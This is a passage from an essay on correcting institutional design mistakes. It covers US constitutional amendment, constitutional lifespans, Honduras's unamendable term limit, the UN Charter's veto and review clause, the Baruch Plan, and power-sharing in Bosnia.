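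In March 1861, Congress proposed an amendment that would have permanently barred it from interfering with slavery within a state, hoping to keep the remaining slave states in the Union. A few states ratified the amendment before the Civil War made it moot. Had it been adopted, Article V's high thresholds would have made this mistake as hard to reverse as any protection of liberty.

The United States abolished slavery through a constitutional amendment, but only after a war that killed more than 600,000 soldiers had made this possible. Congress proposed the Thirteenth Amendment in early 1865, when the seceded states had no votes there. Twenty-seven states had to ratify it, and eight of the first 27 to do so had belonged to the defeated Confederacy.

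The three-quarters rule was not the only cause of the war. Before 1860, few northern politicians proposed national abolition, and for much of the period the slave states held half of the Senate, so they could have blocked an abolition amendment even if it had needed only a simple majority. The southern states began to secede after losing a presidential election, when no such amendment had any prospect of passing. But under the rule, a growing free-state majority had no peaceful way to abolish slavery nationally without the agreement of some slave states.

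Courts have also changed how the Constitution works by reinterpreting it. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton note in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (2007) that American judges filled in the details of a vague eighteenth-century text, even though it gave them no explicit power of constitutional review. In 1954 the Supreme Court ruled against racial segregation in public schools, which it had in effect permitted since 1896. But interpretation can also make matters worse. In *Dred Scott* (1857), the Court held that Black Americans could not be citizens, and it took the Civil War and the Fourteenth Amendment to undo that.

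*Interpreting an Unamendable Text* (2018) explains that when nobody expects a legal text to be amended, judges have to do most of the updating, and they alone decide what it means. Legislators cannot respond to a ruling they dislike by changing the words, as they can with an ordinary statute. People can then rely more confidently on settled protections, such as compensation for property that the government takes. But the text also becomes obsolete, and judges cannot always repair it. For example, they can reconsider what counts as a "cruel and unusual" punishment, but they cannot read "two Senators from each State" to mean three for California.

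In *The Philosophy of Amendment*, the historian Jill Lepore (2024) writes that the Constitution has been effectively unamendable since 1971. The states have ratified one amendment since then, on congressional pay, in 1992, but Congress had proposed it in 1789. Lepore attributes the change partly to political polarisation and partly to originalism, the view that judges should apply the text's original meaning. If she is right, both amendment and the courts have become weaker means of correction, because originalist judges are less willing to make the changes that Congress and the states no longer make.

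### How long constitutions last

The American case is unusual. Elkins and his coauthors traced written constitutions in independent states from 1789 to 2006, excluding the United Kingdom. They counted 792 constitutional systems. Countries had replaced 518 of these and formally suspended 82, leaving 192 in force. They treated a change as an amendment if people followed the existing procedure and as a replacement if they did not. By that test, the US Constitution replaced the Articles of Confederation, even though Congress had asked only for revisions to the Articles.

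*The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* estimates that more than half of constitutions do not last twenty years. Another version of the study, with the same title, gives a mean lifespan of 17 years. In the coauthors' later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, only half last more than nineteen years, which happens to be Jefferson's figure. The match does not vindicate his plan, because he wanted each generation to make a scheduled decision, whereas many of these constitutions ended in wars, coups or changes of regime.

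The 2007 study assumes that the main danger to a constitution comes from an executive who wants more power than it allows. Such an executive can obey the limits, change them legally, or discard the constitution. War and other crises make breaking the limits more tempting, while courts or rivals able to punish violations make it riskier. If amendment is easy, an executive who wants change is more likely to amend the constitution than to replace it.

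The coauthors tested these ideas with survival models, statistical methods that medical researchers use to see which conditions shorten or lengthen patients' lives. Crises raised the risk that a constitution would end, while an inclusive adoption process, a flexible amendment procedure and more specific provisions lowered it. Some of these choices appeared to add decades to a constitution's life. The results come from observing countries, not from an experiment, so countries with calmer politics may simply have been more willing to adopt flexible rules.

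*Norway's constitution beats US rival* (The Local, 2014) reports that Ginsburg and Melton credit the long life of Norway's 1814 constitution chiefly to the ease of changing it. Only 14 of about 900 national constitutions had reached the age of 100. The US Constitution is an exception to the general link between easy amendment and long life, since it is both old and hard to amend. In *The Bases of Longevity in the U.S. Constitution* (University of Texas at Austin), Elkins calls this combination paradoxical and argues that the brief text has survived because it serves as a framework, leaving more for later politics to settle.

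However, a constitution can endure without bringing about successful correction. According to the study, flexible constitutions survive partly because ambitious leaders can rewrite them instead of overthrowing them. A constitution that lasts for that reason may have failed to restrain anyone. A constitution's lifespan also need not match the regime's. Chile's 1980 constitution, which General Pinochet commissioned, outlasted his dictatorship, though with significant amendments. The Dominican Republic went through 29 constitutions, but according to the study its government stayed authoritarian throughout.

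The evidence supports a limited version of the objection to cautious design. When founders make a constitution very hard to amend, people who want change are more likely to abandon it. Founders who set a high amendment threshold to prevent errors have to count the risk of abandonment as well as the repairs the threshold blocks, which makes the break-even condition in the economic model harder to satisfy.

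### Amendment rules and amendment culture

It is also uncertain how much the formal threshold controls the rate of change. *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2014), by Ginsburg and Melton, questions the usual rankings of how hard constitutions are to amend and argues that "amendment culture", a shared set of attitudes about whether amendment is desirable, matters more than the formal rule. Ginsburg and Melton could not observe those attitudes directly across many countries, so they used the rate at which each country had amended its previous constitution as a proxy. That rate predicted later amendment better than the rule in force did.

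A low past rate on that measure may reflect the amendment rule rather than the culture, because a country that replaces its constitution often keeps the old rule. The measure is also hard to apply to the United States, which had only one earlier national constitution, the Articles of Confederation. The Articles were never amended, but their requirement that every state approve an amendment explains that better than any American reluctance to change things.

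Tarabar and Young (2019), in *What Constitutes a Constitutional Amendment Culture?*, measured culture more directly. They compared amendment rates in up to 128 constitutional episodes across 54 countries with Hofstede's indices, which score national cultures on traits such as individualism. More individualistic and long-term-oriented societies amended their constitutions more often, and societies more averse to uncertainty amended them less often. They also note that measures of formal difficulty often fail to predict amendment rates, and that higher difficulty scores sometimes go with more frequent amendment.

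An amendment threshold can have little effect on average and still decide a particular case when a determined minority has just enough votes to block an amendment. But these studies suggest that founders cannot determine how flexible a constitution will be just by choosing a threshold. A 60 percent rule may produce frequent amendments in one country and almost none in another. The founders of a new kind of institution would have no past amendment rate to consult.

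### An unamendable rule in Honduras

The Honduran constitution of 1982 limited presidents to a single term and prohibited amending that limit. Under another article, an official who even proposed changing it would immediately lose office and be barred from public posts for ten years. The drafters had good reason to worry, because Honduras had a long history of military rule and of presidents who stayed in power.

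In 2009 President Manuel Zelaya of Honduras planned a non-binding poll on whether voters should decide in November about calling a constituent assembly, which could write a new constitution. The courts ruled the poll illegal, but he went ahead. His opponents said he wanted to stay in power. He denied it, and the November vote would have taken place on the same day as the election of his successor. On 28 June, the day of the poll, soldiers seized him and flew him to Costa Rica. Congress installed a replacement the same day.

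Drafters had written the term-limit articles to prevent an abuse of power, but defenders of Zelaya's removal relied partly on them to justify a different abuse. Nobody had tried Zelaya for violating the articles, and the constitution itself prohibited the expulsion of Honduran citizens. The Organization of American States suspended Honduras within days, but this did not return him to office.

The limit didn't last either. In April 2015 the constitutional chamber of the Supreme Court declared the ban on re-election inapplicable, partly because it conflicted with political rights. Congress, then led by Juan Orlando Hernández, had removed four of the chamber's five judges in 2012. Hernández was president by the time of the ruling, and he won a second term in a disputed election in 2017. Since the constitution provided no lawful way to change the limit, a handful of judges made the change without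 the debate or large majority that an ordinary amendment would have required.

It is hard to say how much of this the ban on amending the term limit caused. Zelaya's opponents might have found another justification, and compliant judges can set aside an ordinary term limit too. But the ban did not make the limit permanent, and it left voters who wanted to change the limit no lawful way to do so.

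### Vermeule's case against precaution

*Precautionary Constitutionalism*, a chapter of the legal scholar Adrian Vermeule's book *The Constitution of Risk* (2013), describes a long tradition of designing constitutions against the worst case. The pseudonymous "Brutus", who opposed ratification, held that people should never give their rulers a power that could injure them. The philosopher David Hume advised constitution-makers to treat every official as a knave who serves only his own interest. Vermeule rejects this approach as a general policy. His next chapter, *Optimizing Constitutionalism*, gives four objections, many of which he finds in founding-era debates.

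A precaution can be futile because nobody has a reason to enforce it when it is needed. Many opponents of the Constitution wanted to ban standing armies in peacetime. Hamilton replied that a government facing danger would either stretch the exceptions or ignore the ban, as Pennsylvania and Massachusetts had recently shown by raising troops against insurrections. Vermeule adds that judges in emergencies have often treated quite unclear statutes as clear authority for presidential action.

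In *A Fox in the Hedges*, a review of Vermeule's book, Jonathan Turley (2015) agrees that American courts have a "perfectly dismal record" in wars and crises. But he points out that people can violate any rule, and that rules against impeachable offences are not useless just because some presidents commit them. He adds that Vermeule's preferred approach, weighing all the risks together, would be no easier to enforce on a president in a crisis. Turley seems right, because a precaution that fails in the worst emergencies may still prevent abuses in milder ones.

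Other precautions work but create a different danger. A ban on standing armies might protect citizens from their own government while making a foreign invasion more likely. Madison argued that any power to do good can also do harm, and from this Vermeule concludes that the best achievable amount of abuse is above zero. Sunstein makes the same point about environmental precautions.

A precaution can also increase the danger it is meant to prevent. Hamilton warned that if the states rejected union for fear of a national army, they would become rivals and each would keep its own army. Vermeule suggests that if checks on presidents obstruct reform for long enough, the public may welcome a dictator who promises to remove them. He acknowledges that the evidence for this, mostly from Latin America, is contested, because unstable countries may be more likely to choose presidential systems. He also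 cites research that estimates a roughly one in eight chance that term limits make coups by presidents more likely, since a president with no lawful future in office has less to lose.

Expiry dates can go wrong in a similar way. Bruce Ackerman, another legal scholar, proposed that Congress should have to renew a president's emergency powers by larger and larger majorities. Vermeule objects that legislators would grant the powers more readily at the start if they expected them to lapse. Founders may likewise be more willing to accept a badly designed institution if it is only temporary.

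Precautions may do more harm than dealing with problems as they arise. Earlier Supreme Court rulings had barred states from taxing many private companies that did business with the federal government, in case the states used taxes to obstruct it. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes thought this unnecessary. "The power to tax is not the power to destroy while this Court sits," he wrote in 1928, meaning that judges could strike down abusive taxes one by one. The Court later adopted much of his view, and states can now generally tax federal contractors as long as the taxes do not discriminate against them.

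Vermeule recommends weighing the risks of acting and not acting, then adopting the precautions that do more good than harm. This allows heavy safeguards in particular places. It rules out assuming that caution has no drawbacks, or choosing the arrangement with the least bad worst case without asking whether the safeguards could cause that worst case. Turley mainly objects that the method doesn't assign weights to the risks. If presidential self-aggrandisement threatens the constitutional system itself, he argues, it should count for far more than the inconvenience of an unfilled post, and people who disagree about that will reach opposite conclusions from the same list of risks.

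### Who applies the remedy

The strongest objection to relying on later remedies is that nobody may be able to apply them. Vermeule raises it himself when he presents the case for precaution. After a coup, the courts and legislature that should punish it may be gone or survive only for show. He cites Plutarch's life of the Roman consul Publicola, who made it lawful to kill a would-be tyrant without trial if the killer could later prove the crime, because a successful tyrant would be too powerful to try. The law also illustrates Vermeule's warning about precautions, since it gave ambitious Romans an incentive to kill a rival and assemble the proof later.

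Holmes could wait for abusive taxes to appear because no state tax would shut down the Supreme Court. Waiting is much riskier when the harm would disable the people or institutions meant to repair it. The United States abolished slavery because the free states had an army, a functioning Congress and enough people to win a war. Outside governments objected to the coup in Honduras, though they could not reverse it. A singleton would face no outside governments, and by Bostrom's definition it could prevent an internal challenge like the one that ended slavery.

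This reply supports precautions for a fairly narrow set of things, chiefly elections, independent courts, control of the armed forces and the amendment procedure itself. Even for these, the example of Honduras is a reason not to make a rule completely unamendable. Article V's strongest surviving protection is for the states' equal representation in the Senate, which is not in this set. Wyoming can't lose its two senators without its consent, whereas Congress can change the number of Supreme Court justices by an ordinary law.

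## The UN Charter and the Baruch Plan

Many of the delegates from fifty countries who signed the United Nations Charter in San Francisco in June 1945 disliked the veto it gave to five great powers. They accepted it because those powers would not join without it, and because they expected a chance to review the Charter later. A year later, in the Baruch Plan, the United States proposed an international authority to control atomic energy, with strict safeguards from the start, including a rule that no veto could protect a violator. The Charter took effect and still includes the veto, but the atomic authority was never created.

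### A veto that protects itself

The Security Council is the UN body that can impose sanctions and authorise force. Its permanent members are China, France, Russia (until 1991 the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom and the United States. Article 27 of the United Nations Charter lets any nine of the Council's fifteen members settle procedural questions. Every other decision needs nine votes and the agreement of the permanent members, so any one of the five can veto it. A state involved in a dispute must abstain when the Council tries to settle it peacefully, but not when the Council votes on sanctions or force, so a permanent member can veto such measures against itself.

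The great powers had reasons beyond self-interest for wanting the veto. The United States had never joined the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, and Germany, Japan and Italy had left it. An organisation that could vote to fight one of the strongest states might also turn a local crisis into a world war. In this sense the veto is a safety margin against a reckless majority. But it also protects any aggressor that is a permanent member or a friend of one, as smaller states complained at San Francisco.

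*Chapter XVIII* of the United Nations Charter sets the rules for amending it. Under Article 108, an amendment needs the votes of two thirds of the General Assembly, where every state has one vote. Two thirds of the members must then ratify it, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. If 192 of the UN's 193 current members ratified an amendment, it still would not take effect if the remaining one were a permanent member. That member could block the amendment without voting against it, by not ratifying it, and the Charter sets no deadline for ratification.

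Without this protection, the other members could have abolished the veto as soon as the great powers had joined, so the five would hardly have relied on it. But the protection also prevents anyone from correcting the veto without the consent of every government that benefits from it. The members also couldn't repeal the protection first and the veto afterwards, as some scholars suggest doing for equal representation in the US Senate, because any amendment to Article 108 must itself satisfy Article 108.

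### The review conference that never met

Article 109 gave critics of the veto another route. It allows the members to hold a general conference to review the whole Charter if two thirds of the Assembly and any nine members of the Security Council vote for one. No permanent member can veto this decision, and each state would have one vote at the conference. However, the conference could only recommend changes, and all five permanent members would again have to ratify them.

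The drafters also provided that if no conference met in the first ten years, the question of holding one would automatically go on the agenda of the Assembly's tenth annual session, in 1955. A simple majority there and any seven Council members could then call a conference. Campaigners often describe this as a broken promise. The Fiker Institute's *Reforming the UN Charter* (2026), a report on a public event, includes speaker Augusto Lopez-Claros's view that 17 states accepted the Charter only because Article 109 promised a review within ten years, with an implicit promise to end the veto. But the text guaranteed only a vote on whether to hold a conference, and it left the veto holders free to reject whatever the conference proposed.

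Before the 1955 session, American officials expected outright opposition only from the Soviet bloc. But the US State Department's *Position Paper Prepared in the Bureau of International Organization Affairs* also mentions doubts among Commonwealth, western European, Scandinavian and neutral members about deciding on a Charter review conference at that time. The Assembly compromised by deciding that a conference would take place "at an appropriate time" and asking a committee of all the members to consider when and where. The United Nations lists the 21 November vote as 43 to 6, with nine abstentions. *Security Council resolution 110 (1955)* records that the Council agreed on 16 December by nine votes to one. The Soviet Union voted against and France abstained, but neither could block the decision.

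The UN had 60 members when the Assembly voted, so 43 votes would have met even the ordinary two-thirds requirement, and the voting rule did not prevent the conference. Most members were willing in principle to hold one but preferred to wait for a better moment, and later sessions kept the committee going without setting a date. They had some reason to wait, since the Soviet government had just voted against the idea and could refuse to ratify anything that came of it. But the permanent members lost nothing by waiting, because the Charter stayed in force unchanged. Under a reauthorization clause, they would have needed the other members' votes to keep the veto. A promised renegotiation can happen, as it did at Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, but Article 109 gave the veto holders no reason to want one.

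### What the members did change

The members have amended the Charter three times, through votes in 1963, 1965 and 1971. By 1963, decolonisation had more than doubled the membership, and the new states had few seats on the main councils. The General Assembly voted that year to enlarge the Security Council from 11 members to 15 and the Economic and Social Council from 18 to 27. France and the Soviet Union voted against the larger Security Council, and Britain and the United States abstained. Yet all five permanent members had ratified the change by August 1965. They were competing for the new states' support and would probably have lost some of it by refusing.

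Enlargement also made the permanent members slightly more dependent on the others. A decision used to need seven votes out of eleven, so the five permanent members had to win over two others. They now have to win over four. The 1965 amendment adjusted Article 109 to the larger Council, and the 1971 amendment doubled the Economic and Social Council to 54. These were all real corrections, but none removed any member's veto.

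The Security Council's practice has changed more than the Charter's text. Article 27 refers to the permanent members' "concurring votes", and a speaker in the UN General Assembly debate of 1955 asked whether an abstention therefore counted as a veto. The Council was already treating abstentions as not blocking a decision, and the International Court of Justice accepted this in 1971. A permanent member can therefore let a decision pass without endorsing it, which makes the veto less of an obstacle. As with the reinterpretation of the US Constitution, this helped only where the people applying the text were willing to read it more loosely, and no reading of Article 27 could remove the veto altogether.

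Interest in a review conference has recently revived. In September 2025, campaigners, diplomats and scholars launched a coalition named after Article 109 (Global Challenges Foundation, *Article 109 coalition launches at UNGA*, 2025). The Global Governance Forum's *Article 109, for a renewed UN Charter* sets out a timetable in which the Assembly votes in 2027 to hold a conference that opens in 2030. According to Truthdig's opinion article *Momentum, Finally, To Change the UN Charter* (2026), Romania has called in the Assembly for the use of Article 109, and India has raised the subject in the Security Council. In June 2026, the Club de Madrid, a forum of former heads of state and government, called for a conference (Article 109 Coalition, *Former world leaders call for invoking Article 109 in Madrid*, 2026).

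These are statements of support, and the campaign still needs 129 votes in the Assembly and nine in the Council. Bellion-Jourdan (2026), in *Negotiation Process-Design Is Key for Article 109 UN Charter Review*, argues that members could get past the diplomatic deadlock by designing the negotiations better. That may be true of calling the conference and agreeing on its proposals. Ratification is harder because all five permanent members must still ratify, however the negotiations are designed. The 1963 vote suggests that a large majority can sometimes embarrass reluctant permanent members into ratifying. But those members were agreeing to share the Council with more states, a much smaller sacrifice than giving up the veto.

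### An authority for dangerous atomic work

The delegates at San Francisco finished the Charter three weeks before the first atomic test. In December 1945 the American, British and Soviet foreign ministers agreed that the UN should have a commission on atomic energy. According to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the Soviet side insisted on one change to the American plan, which was to make the commission answer on security matters to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

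The State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson, its second-ranking official, to prepare the American position. The committee turned to a board of consultants led by David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power agency. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer was the board's main scientific expert. The board's work, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report. The consultants first considered the obvious proposal, a ban on atomic weapons backed by inspection, and unanimously rejected it.

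Making fuel for power stations involves much the same steps as making explosives for bombs. Inspectors would therefore have to judge what a government intended to do with a lawful plant. One type of uranium plant alone might need 300 inspectors, checking people as well as instruments. The board doubted that able scientists would want such dreary work, or that inspectors could keep up with discoveries that a government was hiding from them. A country that suspected its rivals of cheating would also have a reason to cheat first.

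The board proposed instead that no country should do the dangerous work. An international Atomic Development Authority would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium, run the mines and refineries, operate every plant that made material suitable for bombs, and do all research on atomic explosives. National governments and companies could run small research reactors, produce isotopes for medicine, and eventually operate some power stations, under licence and with fuel leased from the Authority. This would make inspection easier, because any uranium mine that did not belong to the Authority would be illegal, whatever its owners planned to do with the ore.

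The board also planned for failure. It wanted warning signs to appear early enough for other countries to respond, alone or together. It wanted the Authority's plants and stockpiles spread among countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, others would have plants of their own. This design-stage caution is unusual because it does not depend on the institution surviving, and a country facing a violator would not need a court or council to vote in its favour.

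Spreading the plants across countries would have guarded against one country's dominance, but it would also have put the means of making bombs in countries that lacked them. When Bernard Baruch presented the American plan, he estimated that another country would need several years to build a bomb from scratch, but perhaps only 12 months after seizing one of the Authority's plants. Everyone would therefore have had less warning of a new bomb.

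The report contained at least one serious technical mistake. The board hoped to make reactor fuel safe by "denaturing" it, or mixing in another isotope that would spoil it as an explosive. They admitted that a skilled effort could reverse this, but still relied on it to decide what countries could safely do for themselves. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the idea highly speculative and say that history has not borne it out. The board did expect mistakes of this sort, and planned for the Authority to keep revising the line between safe and dangerous work. But it had not yet worked out how to take a reactor back from a country that already had one.

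The board also said little about how anyone would correct the Authority, which would have been close to a singleton in its own field. It suggested that a UN body, "perhaps the Security Council itself", could oversee the Authority as congressional committees supervise American agencies, but using the Security Council would have brought back the veto.

### Who would give up what first

The order of the steps mattered as much as the final design, because only one country had the bomb. The last part of *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, reprinted by the Atomic Archive, puts control of raw materials first, which meant a worldwide geological survey and access to other countries' territory. The Authority would set up laboratories early and take over the production plants later. Research on explosives could come last.

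The United States would release its secrets in a similar order. It would give enough theory at the start for other governments to understand the proposals, more when the Authority was created, and the details of bomb construction only at the end. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures might save a well-equipped rival up to a year of a five-year effort. The plan did not specify when the United States had to stop making bombs. The report pointed out that the United States would still be in a favourable position if the arrangement broke down during the transition.

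The consultants knew that other countries might object to this. They wrote that the Authority could operate under many different schedules, but that the timing could decide whether governments accepted the plan. They left the choice of schedule to negotiators, so the most difficult disagreement remained unresolved.

President Truman gave the negotiations to Baruch, a 75-year-old financier who did not want merely to present somebody else's report. Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) gives his speech to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June. He kept the report's Authority and stages but added penalties for offences such as possessing a bomb, seizing a plant or obstructing the Authority's work. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," he said. He wanted punishment to be quick because a violator might have a bomb before the Council finished debating.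 The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after an adequate system was working and the punishments were in place.

The Acheson-Lilienthal report had omitted any mention of punishment to avoid suggesting distrust of the Soviet Union. Baruch's demand won wide approval in the American press, but according to Time's *Faces to the Sun*, many delegates privately thought the veto clause unrealistic.

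Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Governments would first sign a ban on making and using atomic weapons, and destroy existing ones within three months of the ban taking effect. Arrangements to check compliance would come later, each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would remain. Only the United States had atomic bombs at the time. Zaidi and Dafoe describe the proposal as completely unacceptable to Washington, and say historians believe that Moscow did not expect anyone to accept it.

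Each side wanted the other to take the risk during the transition. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would reveal its uranium deposits and factories while the United States continued to make bombs. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, observed that the Soviets had only two cards to play, American ignorance of their research and of their uranium, and that Baruch was asking to see both first. *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, attacked the stages for similar reasons. The objection also applied to the Acheson-Lilienthal report, so dropping Baruch's veto clause would not have answered it.

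Soviet officials also distrusted the proposed Authority. The United States and its allies had a majority in the UN, and a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation predicted that the controlling body would in reality be American. Soviet officials saw the veto as their only protection against an institution that could inspect the country, close its plants and punish it by majority vote. Baruch thought the veto would protect countries that cheated, and both dangers were real.

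The Commission adopted the plan on 30 December 1946 with ten votes in favour and the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). Gromyko argued that removing the veto over punishments contradicted the Charter. The Commission's report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto the American attempt to create an exception to the veto. Discussion continued into 1948 without result, and the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

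### Whether there was an agreement to lose

Demanding full safeguards does harm if it prevents a weaker but useful agreement. Suppose a treaty with the safeguards is worth 100 compared with no treaty, and one without them is worth 60. If the demand cuts the chance of agreement from 50 percent to 20 percent, the expected value falls from 30 to 20. If it cuts the chance from 2 percent to 1 percent, the expected value falls only from 1.2 to 1. And if a treaty without safeguards would be worse than none, perhaps because honest countries would disarm while a dishonest one secretly built bombs, insisting on the safeguards is right even if it ruins the negotiations.

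Baruch and many American officials held the last view. The historical evidence mostly supports the second, that there was little chance of agreement anyway. Stalin had started a crash bomb programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. In October 1946 a Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his government wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up America's.

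There are some signs that the Soviet position moved. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by the historian David Holloway, draws on cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. In November 1946 Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. By December, Gromyko accepted that inspectors could make routine decisions by majority vote, and Kihss reported that the veto over punishments was the only major disagreement left. The Department of Energy's account, in which neither side showed any inclination to move, is therefore a little too simple. But Holloway does not conclude that Stalin wanted an agreement. One of the Soviet delegation's scientific advisers had warned that appearing to oppose all verification made its position look weak, and a reasoned alternative would help deny the Americans any political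 advantage from the bomb.

Zaidi and Dafoe judge the failure "overdetermined", meaning several causes were each probably enough to produce it. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would have exposed Soviet military secrets and might have helped American planners choose targets. The American armed forces, which were shrinking fast, wanted the bomb to deter a Soviet invasion of Europe. Clearer policy and better negotiators would probably not have overcome these obstacles. They think success would have needed very different circumstances, such as equal military strength on both sides, or a more accommodating Soviet leadership if Stalin had died early. They also caution that this is a single case and that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones.

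So the demand to remove the veto probably did not prevent an agreement, but it was still a poor choice of safeguard. Wallace, Acheson and the journalist Walter Lippmann all pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond however they liked despite a veto, including by going to war. Even the report that the Commission adopted noted that a grave violation might trigger the right of self-defence in the Charter. Majority voting might have helped with lesser penalties such as sanctions. But Baruch had told the public that removing the veto was essential, which left him little room to trade that demand for something more useful, such as earlier access for inspectors.

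American officials also misjudged how long they could wait. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, believed that the Soviet Union lacked enough good uranium, and one American war plan was based on the monopoly probably lasting until 1956. But the senior science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. If the monopoly was going to last a decade, refusing an imperfect deal seemed to carry little risk. Once the Soviet Union had its own bomb, the United States could no longer offer to give up its monopoly in exchange for international control.

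Some people proposed imposing the safeguards by force. In 1949 George Eliot, a military analyst, suggested that the United States order Moscow to accept the Baruch Plan or face atomic attacks on its nuclear facilities. An authority founded this way might have had excellent inspectors and no vetoes, but the defeated side would have had good reason to think it was a tool of the victor.

Without an agreement, the number of atomic and hydrogen bombs rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959, and Britain, France and China had tested weapons by 1964. Governments later built a more modest system through the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. This system leaves dangerous plants in national hands and relies heavily on inspection, which the 1946 board thought could never be enough alone. It has not stopped every new nuclear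 power, but enough governments were willing to join it, and it has lasted.

### What the veto bought

The Charter's founders made the opposite choice by giving the permanent members a veto, and they got the membership they wanted. No permanent member has ever left the UN. The Soviet Union boycotted the Security Council for several months in 1950, but its delegate returned after the remaining members authorised the defence of South Korea. The veto gives a great power a strong reason to attend, because it must be present to block a decision.

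It is hard to say that the founders should have refused the veto. If the United States and the Soviet Union would otherwise have stayed out, a better voting rule would have governed a much weaker organisation. If the founders made a mistake, it was to treat Article 109, the Charter's review procedure, as a remedy. Before joining, the smaller states had some influence over the terms because they could threaten to stay out. Afterwards they had only the review procedure, whose results the permanent members could ignore. The opponents of the US Constitution, by contrast, were still strong enough after ratification to get the Bill of Rights.

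An expiry date on the veto, like the one on the American slave-trade proviso, would have been a stronger remedy, but there is no evidence that the great powers of 1945 would have accepted one. The expiry could also have been dangerous, forcing a nuclear-armed state to choose between leaving the UN and letting its rivals vote on using force against it.

The founders might have achieved more by entrenching less. To protect the bargain, they needed to require unanimity among the five permanent members only for changes to the veto, the Security Council's powers and the amendment rule itself. Article 108 requires it for changes to every other article as well. Even to add 27 seats to the Economic and Social Council, which has no veto and cannot send troops, members had to wait for all five to ratify.

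## Power-sharing in Bosnia and South Africa

Groups that fear one another can face the same problem as the great powers of 1945. They will not join a common government without protection, and the protection they demand may outlast the danger. In 1995, after a war that killed about 100,000 people, Bosnia and Herzegovina adopted power-sharing with no end date. South African negotiators had agreed in 1993 to share power until 1999.

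### Three peoples and their vetoes

American and European mediators brokered the Bosnian settlement at an air base near Dayton, Ohio, in November 1995. Annex 4 of the peace agreement became the country's constitution. It divides the country into two "Entities": the Federation of Bosnia and Herzegovina, where most people are Bosniac (mainly Muslim) or Croat (Catholic), and Republika Srpska, where most are Serb (Orthodox). The preamble in the Office of the High Representative's *Constitution of Bosnia and Herzegovina* calls Bosniacs, Croats and Serbs the "constituent peoples" and everybody else "Others". In 1991 Bosniacs were 43 percent of the population, Serbs 31 percent and Croats 17 percent, so any two peoples could outvote the third.

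Bosnia has a three-member Presidency instead of a single head of state. Voters in the Federation elect a Bosniac and a Croat, and voters in Republika Srpska elect a Serb. The three run foreign policy together, and each has civilian command over the armed forces, so no ethnic group can take over the army or the embassies by winning one election. If they cannot agree, two can outvote the third. The outvoted member then has three days to declare the decision destructive of a vital interest of his or her Entity. The decision lapses if two thirds of the relevant legislators confirm the declaration within ten days. These are the members of Republika Srpska's assembly for the Serb member, and the Bosniac or Croat delegates in the Federation's upper house for the other two.

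Every law needs the approval of both chambers of parliament. The House of Representatives has 42 members, 28 from the Federation and 14 from Republika Srpska. The House of Peoples has five Bosniacs, five Croats and five Serbs, so the largest people cannot pass laws alone. Two peoples acting together would still have ten of the fifteen votes, but the vital-interest veto protects the third. If most of one people's delegates declare a proposal destructive of their people's vital interest, it needs a majority among the delegates of each people. The constitution does not define a vital interest. Under a separate rule, two thirds of the members from either Entity can block a decision, so the votes of ten of Republika Srpska's 14 representatives may be enough.

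The protections helped persuade the three sides to stop fighting, and the peace has held. Their main drawback is that they make it hard for the government to act. In 2005 the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, concluded that the combined rules made effective government extremely difficult, if not impossible. Delegates had rarely used the vital-interest veto by then. The commission worried more about its preventive effect, since politicians may never propose a measure they expect to be vetoed.

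Delegates can also block laws by staying away. The House of Peoples cannot meet unless at least three delegates of each people attend, so three absentees from the same people can stop it. In spring 2026, according to the Office of the High Representative's *69th Report of the High Representative for Implementation of the Peace Agreement* (2026), every law that the lower chamber had recently passed was waiting there, including some needed to start talks on joining the European Union. Kosmo's *Nach Jahren des Stillstands* reports that the House of Peoples later approved two judicial reforms at first reading.

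People protected by the rules often see the obstruction differently. In 2026 the Constitutional Court annulled a decision about appointing the country's chief negotiator with the EU because only the lower chamber had approved it. Officials in Republika Srpska welcomed the ruling as a guarantee against decisions that would harm Serbs, according to European Western Balkans' *Constitutional Court calls for Law on Chief Negotiator* (2026).

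### The people left out

Only people who declare themselves Bosniac, Croat or Serb can stand for Bosnia's Presidency or sit in its House of Peoples. They must also live in the right Entity, so a Serb in the Federation or a Bosniac in Republika Srpska cannot stand for the Presidency. These rules shut out about 130,000 "Others" and more than 250,000 members of the three peoples who live in the wrong Entity, judging by 2013 census figures in the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Kovačević v. Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2025). Both counts include children, and together they come to about 11 percent of the population. No test of ethnicity exists, so a Roma or Jewish politician could get around the ethnic requirement by claiming to belong to one of the three peoples.

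The mediators knew about this defect. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Sejdić and Finci v. Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2009) recounts that the principles agreed before Dayton did not include these rules, and that the mediators reportedly accepted them reluctantly because some of the warring parties insisted. The mediators expected a conflict with human rights law, so they added an article giving the European Convention on Human Rights priority over "all other law", hoping it would help phase the exclusions out.

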